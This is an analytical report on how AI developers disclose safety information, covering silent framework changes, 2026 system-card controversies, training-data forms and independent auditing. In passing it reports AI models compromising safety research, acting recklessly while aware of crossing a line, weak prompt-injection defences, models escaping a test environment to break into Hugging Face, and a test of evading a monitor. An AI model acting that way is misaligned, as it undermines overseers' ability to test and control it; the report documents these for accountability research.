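Zhu is the study's only author, and no other person checked the coding independently. A Claude model did the first round of coding under Zhu's written rules, and Claude models also repeated the coding to test its reliability. Anthropic makes Claude, and 165 of the 392 changes come from Anthropic's revisions. Nothing in the results suggests that the model favoured Anthropic, but a human coder or another company's model would have been a better check.

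The lenient rate depends heavily on judgement. It fell from 53 to 30 percent after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. Two other Claude models that coded a sample of 50 commitments often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. Their agreement score on announcements was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Their strict rates for the sample were 52 and 55 percent, compared with Zhu's 58.

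The rate also depends on the unit counted. If a company splits one promise into three and its account mentions none of them, the method counts three silent changes instead of one. When Zhu counted sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent. Nobody has applied the method to other documents, such as hospital safety rules, so we can't tell whether 64 percent is unusually high.

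The main finding holds despite these doubts. In every version of the count, readers who relied on a company's own account of the changes would have missed or only partly understood about half or more of them. Zhu's method also detects small wording changes that the similarity scores in *Lazy Prices* would miss.

### Whether bad news makes AI documents worse

No published study appears to have tested whether AI safety documents get longer or harder to read when the results are bad, as accounting researchers have done for 10-Ks. Anthropic's June and July cards fit that pattern, since the longer one describes the more dangerous model, but they fit equally well with the innocent explanation that a more dangerous model needs more documentation.

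Comparing results within a single card would be more promising, because the developer, model and date would be the same for every result. A researcher could mark each result as better or worse than the previous model's, then check how many words the developer wrote about it, how far into the document it appeared and whether the summary mentioned it. A long card is a burden to other readers, but it would contain enough results to compare.

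## What readers found in AI safety documents, and how fast

If a safety document's length hides what matters, readers should take a long time to find it. Several cases from 2026 show how long readers took and what the developer did afterwards.

### A safeguard that users couldn't see

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Claude Mythos 5, which went only to a small group of vetted partners, is the same model with some safeguards removed. When someone asked Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice.

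In the system card, Anthropic also described a safeguard for requests about building frontier AI models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but deliberately less well, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. The passage was in section 1.5, which starts on page 13 of the 319-page card.

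A reader on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, quoted the passage 52 minutes after someone posted a link to Anthropic's card there. The table shows what else readers picked out in the first hour, with page numbers from the revised edition.

| Minutes after the link appeared | What a reader picked out | Where it is in the card |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Scores on about 20 tests of ability | Capabilities section, from page 251 |
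| 13 | The model sometimes acts recklessly while aware that it is crossing a line | Summary, page 4 |
| 42 | A lower score than a Google model on a finance test | Page 290 |
| 44 | A link to Hacker News in a list of blocked web addresses | Appendix, from page 316 |
| 52 | The hidden safeguard | Section 1.5, from page 13 |
| 54 | Worse responses to users who talk about suicide and self-harm | Summary, page 3 |

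Together, these readers reached both ends of the document in under an hour, although most of them probably searched or skimmed. The people in the adding-up experiment couldn't divide the work this way.

The same day, the developer Ready (2026) explained in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* why the safeguard mattered to people who would never train a frontier model. Ready described training small models for a travel app. If Claude gave bad advice about one of them, Ready couldn't tell whether Claude had made a mistake, the problem had no solution or the safeguard had been triggered. Ready read closely but still got a detail wrong, writing that the safeguard affected 0.03 percent of developers when the figure was for traffic.

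Press coverage followed within a day. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported criticism from researchers who build open models, a former Anthropic employee and AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Anthropic told Goldman that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. It rewrote section 1.5 on June 11, two days after publishing it. Under the new version, flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8, and users would see this every time.

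Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduced Anthropic's explanation for using a hidden safeguard. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and blocks fewer innocent requests, so Anthropic could release the model sooner.

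Someone who read only Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), would not have learned about the safeguard on frontier AI development. In it, Anthropic promised to discuss "each of Fable 5’s new safeguards in turn", but left that one out. It covered the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers.

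The card's executive summary didn't mention it either. In the June 11 edition of the summary, Anthropic described Fable 5's safeguards as covering "high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity". That edition's changelog lists no change to the summary, so the original was presumably the same.

The paragraph was plainly worded and appeared near the front of the card, in a section headed "Novel safeguards", so Goldman's description of it as "buried" seems too strong. Anthropic's omissions from the announcement and the summary probably hid the safeguard more than the card's length did. The card also discussed the subject in several places. Anthropic revised section 1.5, a passage on page 54 about research at other AI developers, and another on page 250 about the model's welfare.

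But the safeguard was designed to be invisible, so users were unlikely to learn of it except from the card. Although the card was long, critics still found the facts they needed to get the safeguard changed.

### Worse results beneath a reassuring headline

A team of six at Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety examined whether the card presented the model as better than the evidence showed, which is harder to spot than a single paragraph. They concluded that in places it did. They gave three examples of safety results that had got worse, which they said Anthropic gave little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. The table shows them beside what Anthropic wrote in the executive summary.

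| Simula's example | Anthropic's summary |
|---|---|
| In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research | Doesn't mention this test. Rates the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and slightly behind another recent model, Mythos Preview |
| Mythos 5 and its safeguards are worse at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads | Rates the model as broadly comparable to the same two models, and reports the best result yet on one outside test |
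| The model handles self-harm risks less well | Reports "some regressions", largely dealt with by new instructions in Anthropic's own app |

The first example supports Simula's criticism best. The institute is a British government body that tests AI models, and its alignment results start on page 129. Simula explains "compromising safety research" as working against attempts to test the model. That seems worth a sentence in the summary, and no Hacker News reader mentioned it in the first hour. But Simula's article gives only the ratio, and a sevenfold rise from 0.5 to 3.5 percent would mean something very different from a rise from 10 to 70 percent.

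The self-harm example is weaker because Anthropic disclosed the problem on the first page of the summary, and a Hacker News reader noticed it within the hour. Specialists disagree about prompt injection. A reviewer who covers each major card thought Mythos 5 matched the best earlier performance.

Simula also found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest test scores, because these depend on Anthropic's own testing software, very large computing budgets or settings the public can't use. It found similar limitations in OpenAI's and Google's cards, and similar declines in safety in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about how its models compare with others.

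Simula's article describes both models as shut down, so it appeared no earlier than June 12, three days after the release, when Anthropic suspended access to comply with a US government export-control order. The article includes no reply from Anthropic, and none of Anthropic's corrections to the card up to June 25 concerns the three results. By contrast, Anthropic had apologized for the hidden safeguard in about a day. One likely reason for the difference is that the safeguard degraded something people were paying for, while a test of whether a model undermines safety research needs some explanation before people get angry about it.

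### A summary that didn't match the body

Anthropic rated alignment risk, meaning the risk that the model causes harm by acting against its developer's intentions, as "low" in the executive summary of the June card but "very low" in the full assessment in section 2.4. A June 11 revision changed "behaviour" to "behavior" but left the wrong rating in the summary. Anthropic corrected it on June 25, 16 days after the release. The changelog doesn't record who noticed the error.

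The mistake made the model look riskier than Anthropic believed, so it does not suggest concealment, but it could still mislead people who relied on the summary. In its card for Fable 5.1 later in the year, Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because reports of incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Someone relying on the uncorrected June summary would have seen "low" both times and missed the increase.

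The launch announcement could have added to the confusion, because Anthropic described the model's level of misaligned behaviour in automated tests as "low", which is a different measurement. An AI tool asked to find the June rating could plausibly have returned either answer and supported it with a quotation from Anthropic.

Summaries are the obvious remedy for length, but they also state each conclusion a second time, and few readers will check the two versions against each other. This error concerned a single word that anyone could compare, but a difference in emphasis, such as the one Simula complained about, is much harder to prove and correct.

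### OpenAI and the wording of its framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out.

A High rating brings extra duties under the framework. Within five days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped one of them, safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so skipping the safeguards would breach California law.

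Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's response that it needed these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous.

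Whoever is right, a reader needed several documents or passages to follow the argument. The framework contained the commitment, while the card for one model contained OpenAI's interpretation of it and, in the technical parts, evidence about autonomy. OpenAI reported there that GPT-5.3-Codex had completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for the previous Codex model, and wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A model can improve and still fall short of a threshold, so that sentence doesn't prove a breach. But OpenAI also said it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement, which leaves outsiders with little to check.

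Different readers also looked for different things. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a regular reviewer praised OpenAI for choosing the High rating when it couldn't rule out the danger. The Midas Project asked what the rating required OpenAI to do next, which meant reading the card alongside the framework.

The attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quoted specialists who thought the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had defined suitable safeguards.

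Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models were at that level on a plain reading of the definition, but that this was arguable. The definition refers to finding unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the break-in would qualify. Johnston added that models which had operated alone for days clearly had long-range autonomy. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about the rating but promised a technical report.

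Someone spotted the first ambiguity within five days of the card's publication, but people were still arguing about the same safeguards more than five months later. Finding a vague commitment is much easier than getting a developer to accept one interpretation of it.

### Incidents that weren't in any document

The July break-in didn't trigger SB 53's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. Readers therefore depended on the company for news of such incidents.

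California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of AI agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. If the figures are right, at least 53 incidents were missing from the public record. These may have been less serious than the published ones, and the complaint gives only the state's side.

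Careful reading would not have uncovered those incidents. Bonta's office had opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53, and is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation of the unfair competition law.

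This is a case of alleged omission, so it says little about whether length hides anything.

### How regular readers get through a long card

Few people read a 300-page card from beginning to end. The reviewer who admitted to skipping parts of the June card splits the work into several articles, starting with safety and leaving general abilities and model welfare for later. For the Fable 5.1 card, the reviewer again focused on what had changed and said the introduction had no meaningful changes. That was probably right, but Anthropic had described the hidden safeguard in the June card's introduction, so a reader who skipped introductions out of habit would have missed that card's most controversial paragraph.

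The same reviewer compared successive cards and noticed that, over several releases, Anthropic's assessments of its most serious thresholds, for novel biological weapons and for automated AI research, had come to rely less on formal tests and more on judgement. Someone who studied only the latest card would have had trouble seeing this change.

In flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Fable*, a critical blogger claimed to have read the whole "bloated" report so that others wouldn't have to. The post started in the middle of the report, on page 202, with a test of whether the model can carry out a harmful task without a monitor noticing. It also credited Anthropic with a more internally consistent card than the previous one, although the original card's summary and body gave different ratings for alignment risk.

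Fable 5's safeguards prevented it from discussing its own system card, so the regular reviewer asked Opus 4.8 about the card instead. Opus 4.8 did the job well, but it is also an Anthropic model.

These habits partly make up for each other's gaps, because someone who goes straight to the test results will notice different things from someone who looks for changes. But nearly everyone skips text that stays the same from card to card, so a weak test that a developer has described in the same words for a year may get less attention than a new one that is no worse.

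### What nobody noticed

Of these cases, readers found the hidden safeguard fastest, and it is probably the least typical. One paragraph in ordinary English explained it, and the people it affected were customers already using the model. A disappointing result on a biological weapons test needs a specialist to interpret it, and most of the people at risk are not customers. Anthropic and OpenAI also attract far more readers than smaller developers, so a flaw in a card that few people read might go unnoticed for much longer.

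The larger problem is that we only hear about the passages somebody found. Four quick discoveries would be reassuring if there were only five things to find, but alarming if there were a hundred. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them and checking how many turn up in a second catch. Researchers could estimate the number of important problems in a system card in a similar way, by having two teams list them independently and checking how many appear on both lists.

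Suppose the first team finds 20 problems and the second finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so it probably found about half of all of them:

15 ÷ (10 ÷ 20) = 30.

The teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different problems, so about five would remain. This is probably an underestimate, because some problems are easier to spot than others and both teams tend to find the easy ones. The method also can't detect anything the developer left out of the card. But it would give a rough idea of how much expert readers miss, which these cases can't provide.

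## Standard forms for AI companies and online platforms

A regulator who doubts that readers will find the important results in a 300-page card could require developers to report them in a fixed form, as the SEC did for the figures in company accounts. AI companies and online platforms now fill in forms too. Training data rules offer the best comparison because California and the European Union both require AI companies to publish a summary of their training data, but only the EU supplies a form.

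### Training data, with a form and without

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) lists the twelve items a developer must cover, including who owns the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. The law requires only a "high-level summary" and sets no layout. Legislators softened an earlier requirement for "a description" after industry objected, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

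The companies' answers vary widely. OpenAI covers all its systems in fewer than 300 words. Google uses one brief statement for services ranging from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic goes through the items one by one and explains some of its methods. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) is also a numbered list, but its entry on the purpose of the datasets describes the company's mission to unite emotional intelligence with IQ. Goodwin points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named any datasets.

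The European Commission published its template in July 2025. Companies tick boxes for the amount of data and fill in separate fields for public datasets, web crawlers (programs that collect web pages), user data and AI-generated data. OpenAI has filed under both laws. To show what the form adds, the table compares OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* with its seven-page European form, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

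| Subject | California, all OpenAI systems | EU form, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | "Trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| Named public datasets | None | Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages (no edition given) |
| Crawler | Not mentioned | GPTBot |
| Websites crawled | Not mentioned | Types of site, such as "legal and government resources", but no addresses |
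| Start of collection | About 2018 | About March 2013 |
| AI-generated data | Used | Made with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed other models |

The European form is more informative in every row except the one a newspaper or novelist would care about most. The template requires a list of the top 10 percent of the domain names a company crawled, as Pinsent Masons explains, but OpenAI instead described the kinds of site.

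The two start dates also conflict, and the European one falls before OpenAI existed. Both could be correct if one is when OpenAI began collecting data and the other is when somebody first saved the oldest pages. A reader can't tell, because a date field alone doesn't show what the date refers to.

### What the European form achieved

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, has been looking for the European summaries and grading them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search ending on January 12, 2026 found only five. At about that time, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. The duty had applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine anyone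 until August 2, 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, three days before fines became possible. The lab had found 39 summaries by August 7 and 80 by early December. It thinks another 46 models should have one.

The largest companies mostly ignored the form for a year, until fines became possible. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that each was waiting for another to go first, and that they may also have been reluctant to admit that they all train on much the same public data.

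AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades the summaries from A+ to F. Seven received an A+ for usefulness, all from four smaller developers (Pleias, Bria AI, OpenLLM France and the Swiss AI Initiative). Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+. AIAL judges usefulness largely from the standpoint of people trying to enforce their rights, so a computer scientist might grade differently. Regardless of how the summaries are graded, no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, though the template has a field for them, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

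The lab also had trouble finding the documents. Its researchers found some by accident, and OpenAI's were on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. The wording was often noncommittal. For example, Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did.

A vague answer is easier to spot in a fixed field than in a paragraph. Anyone can see that OpenAI's entry for domain names contains no domain names, and a regulator can write to ask why. OpenAI's California summary, by contrast, touches on all twelve items and has no obvious gap. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*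 reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with copyright rules, and had contacted those that hadn't published the training-data form.

California has nothing similar. AB 2013 names no enforcing agency, and Shen and colleagues expect cases to go through the state's unfair competition law, at up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that discloses fully also gives copyright holders evidence for much larger claims, so vague disclosure is less risky than clear disclosure. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to disclose trade secrets. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing (Orr 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*).

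### Thousands of sources in no order

Shen and colleagues identify three gaps in data disclosure laws. A law may not require the information needed to serve its purpose, nobody may enforce it, or the information may change nothing. Copyright is their clearest example of missing information. No current law gives authors a way to look up whether a company trained on a particular book, and knowing that the datasets include copyrighted material doesn't tell them.

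They also warn of companies that comply on paper by "listing thousands of data sources without meaningful prioritization", or by using vague phrases such as "publicly available online content". OpenAI and its competitors have so far been vague. The European rule could have produced excessively long lists instead. If a company crawled 20 million domains, its top 10 percent would be two million.

Whether a list of two million web addresses counts as dilution depends on its format. Nobody could read the whole list in a PDF, but a publisher could find its own website in a searchable file within seconds. Length does much less harm when each reader needs one entry and knows which one. Readers of a system card usually don't know what they are looking for, so length is a bigger problem there.

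The rule was also unclear. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that companies couldn't tell whether to apply the 10 percent to text, images and video separately or together, and that this vagueness might encourage them to disclose less.

Over-reporting can be the safest course for a company. After a US law required allergen labels for sesame, sesame began to appear as an ingredient in more foods, because the penalty for listing it needlessly was lower than the penalty for omitting it. AI companies do something similar when they state that their data "may" include personal information. The statement protects the company and would be true of almost any large model.

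### Online platforms and 353 million records

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to send the Commission a record each time they remove a post, suspend an account or otherwise restrict what a user can do. Each record has fixed fields, such as the kind of restriction, the rule the user broke and whether software made the decision. The Commission publishes the records in a database that opened in September 2023.

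Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci studied the database's first 100 days in *The DSA's Transparency Database*. Eight social media platforms submitted 353 million records in that time, or about 41 a second. That is too many for anyone to read, though researchers could still count them. Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs analysed 156 million records from two months and found that TikTok took more than 350 times as many moderation decisions per user as X. Platforms rarely gave misinformation as the reason for a decision. X reported that it used no automated moderation.

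Fixed fields also made false or careless entries easier to catch. Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a substantial share of the records were inconsistent, with X's the worst. They concluded that platforms had only partly followed the database's structure, and that it didn't fully suit what platforms needed to report. Some common entries were uninformative. For example, platforms often justified restrictions by saying that the content fell outside the scope of their service, a reason that could cover almost anything.

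The database doesn't contain the posts themselves, so researchers can't use it to judge whether a decision was right. For example, they can learn how often a platform removes posts for hate speech, but not whether those posts were hateful.

Platforms must also publish periodic summary reports, and at first each chose its own layout. In November 2024 the Commission adopted common templates. Platforms had to start collecting data for them in July 2025, with the first reports due in early 2026. The templates use the same categories as the database, so outsiders can check a platform's totals against its individual records. Platforms must also report how often their automated systems make mistakes, but they measure this themselves.

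The DSA's lesson for AI safety is limited. Platforms make a great many similar moderation decisions, so counting them reveals patterns. An AI developer reports perhaps only a few hundred results for a new model, and the most important one may be unlike all the others.

### Forms proposed for AI safety

STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard by Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga and colleagues, is the proposal most relevant to dilution. It covers tests of AI models' dangerous abilities, starting with chemical and biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and wrote a three-page template. A developer using it would explain why a test is relevant to a real threat, how it graded the answers, how hard it tried to get the model's best performance, how people performed on the same test and how the results affected its conclusions.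 STREAM doesn't prescribe which tests to run.

The EU's Code of Practice already includes a Model Documentation Form, which covers facts such as a model's size, licence, training process and training energy use. Companies keep it ready for the AI Office and for businesses that build on the model, but the public doesn't normally see it. The form mostly describes how the model was built. Safety results go in a separate report to the AI Office, and that report has no common format.

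Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm, favours a much shorter "model facts" label for the public, based on the nutrition label. It would list basic facts such as who built the model, when they released it and what it is for. The firm has invested in AI developers including Mistral, xAI and Thinking Machines, which could produce such a label cheaply. SB 53 already requires seven similar facts. A label without test results would be easy to read but would omit everything a developer might want to hide.

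Other proposals cover subjects that current documents handle badly. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) designed a table for models that companies use in their own research. Some entries could be a number or a choice from a list, such as how long models usually work unsupervised (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. California's rules on reporting internal-use risks don't specify entries like these. Since some answers would interest competitors and thieves, Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders.

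Optional fields don't seem to work well. Chae, Kim and colleagues' *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, where the standard card has optional sections on risks and limitations. Almost all the models had a card, but only three quarters of them included anything specific to safety. A model's popularity didn't predict how much safety information its card contained, but the identity of its developer did. This suggests that disclosure depends more on companies' own habits than on what users want.

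Zhu's proposal to make developers list every material change to a safety framework, and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework, would also work well as a form. Each row could hold the old wording, the new wording and a choice between "stronger", "weaker" and "neither". A developer might choose the wrong label, but readers could check it against the two wordings.

### One test as a tagged record

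Suppose that an invented developer, Acme AI, tests whether its new model can solve problems that come up in a laboratory when someone is trying to grow a dangerous virus. In its system card, Acme writes that the model "remained below our threshold of concern". That is true. A tagged record of the same test might contain the following:

| Field | Acme's entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Acme 5, as released, with safeguards switched off for the test |
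| Test | Virus laboratory problems, second edition, 200 questions |
| Threshold | 65% correct, fixed before testing |
| Result | 120 of 200 correct (60%) |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval: 53% to 67% |
| Who ran it | Acme's own staff |
| Change since the last model | Up 15 points on the 160 questions in both editions; Acme replaced the other 40 |

The uncertainty comes from the number of questions. For a score of 60 percent on 200 questions, the standard error is

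√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.035,

and a 95 percent interval extends about twice that far, or 7 points, on either side. The threshold of 65 percent lies inside the interval, so Acme can't be confident that the model's true ability is below it. The model also gained 15 points over its predecessor, and another gain like that would take the next one well past the threshold. Acme's sentence contained none of this.

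Software could collect such records from every system card and sort them by how close each result came to its threshold. Acme's result would appear near the top even if the card discussed it on page 240. If Acme dropped the test next year, the old record would have no successor, so the omission would be easy to spot.

Comparing companies would be harder, because Acme's score on one test can't be measured against a competitor's score on another. Regulators could borrow the EU's remedy for custom XBRL tags and require each developer to link its test to a broader standard category, such as help with making known viruses. Readers could then find every company's tests on that subject, but they still couldn't rank the companies by score.

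### What no field can hold

The record doesn't include Acme's reasons for choosing 65 percent, for treating a score on written questions as a predictor of what a person could do in a laboratory, or for releasing a model that scored so close to that threshold. These are judgements that a company has to argue for. A form could include a box for the reasoning, but the answer could be as padded or vague as a system card.

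A form might also omit the most useful sentence. A field for whether Anthropic's June 2026 model had reached the threshold for novel biological weapons would have contained only "no", without the company's warning that this judgement was much less clear than before. Anthropic now relies less on formal tests for its most serious thresholds, so the part of a risk assessment that fits into a form may be shrinking.

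Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers constantly make choices about what counts as safe, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose them as choices. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Acme could record, for example, that it stopped testing when its budget ran out rather than when its results stopped changing. That would be an improvement, though Acme would still give its reasons in prose. Orr finds a similar problem with training data. Existing documents show roughly what went into a model but very little about why, and because companies write them afterwards, they make a messy series of decisions look orderly.

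### Objections to forms

Good evidence supports the charge that forms invite box-ticking, since AIAL accuses most companies that provided European summaries of doing it. But the companies that gave empty answers on the form gave even emptier ones in California, which had no form. A form's fields make evasion visible, but this is useful only if someone with the power to ask questions is looking.

Another objection is that a standard form would tie a young science to its current methods. Charnock and colleagues want companies to report two particular tests of AI research ability, but note in the same paper that the most capable models may soon be too good for those tests to be informative. A statute that named tests would go out of date quickly. STREAM mostly avoids this problem because it specifies what a developer reports about a test and leaves the choice of test open. New York's new office,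 which can adopt rules, could also revise a form faster than California's legislature.

The worry about small firms looks weaker. The best European summaries came from small developers, some of which train mainly on open or licensed data and so have less to hide. In California, only large developers have to summarise their risk assessments, and a company that can write a 300-page card can also put its results in a table. The worry would be much stronger if a state extended the form to the individuals and small teams who share most of the models on Hugging Face.

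The hardest objection to answer is that developers could game a standard form. A developer that knows which number will go in the record can choose an easy test, set a lenient threshold or train its model to do badly on that kind of question. Requiring developers to set the threshold before testing would help, as would the field for changes since the last model. Neither would stop a company from choosing an easy test, but specialists could more easily notice that choice.

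A standard form also does not ensure that its entries are accurate. The nutrition label was short, standard and easy to read, but Shen and colleagues report that when the US Food and Drug Administration sampled foods at random in 1994, 48 percent of the products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Regulators later gave up random sampling.

### Outsiders who can check

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that no amount of public disclosure can establish trust in frontier developers, because many of the important details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. Readers usually can't tell how a developer ran a published test or whether it softened or withheld bad findings. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors with access to non-public information, including the models' inner workings, records of decisions and interviews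 with staff. Several of these researchers work for organisations that already assess AI companies, so they have a stake in the answer, but that doesn't determine whether their argument is sound.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and say the top two aren't yet feasible.

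Two companies have since given assessors more access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

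These arrangements can help check whether a company's disclosures are true, while forms make them clearer. METR's staff could discover that Acme had run a virus test three times and reported only the lowest score, which readers of the record could not learn. But Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors and agreed the terms with them, whereas a bank examiner works for the government and the bank can't dismiss them. No law in California, New York or the EU obliges the two companies to continue the arrangements.

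Giving assessors access doesn't remove the need for clear documents either, because most people will know an assessor's work only through a report, which can be as long and hard to follow as a system card. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to have a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. They also want findings to expire automatically when the facts they rest on change, so that a company can't keep citing an assessment of a model it has since altered. Acme's record would then need two more fields, one for the name of the outsider who checked the result and one for the date or model version at which the check stops being valid.
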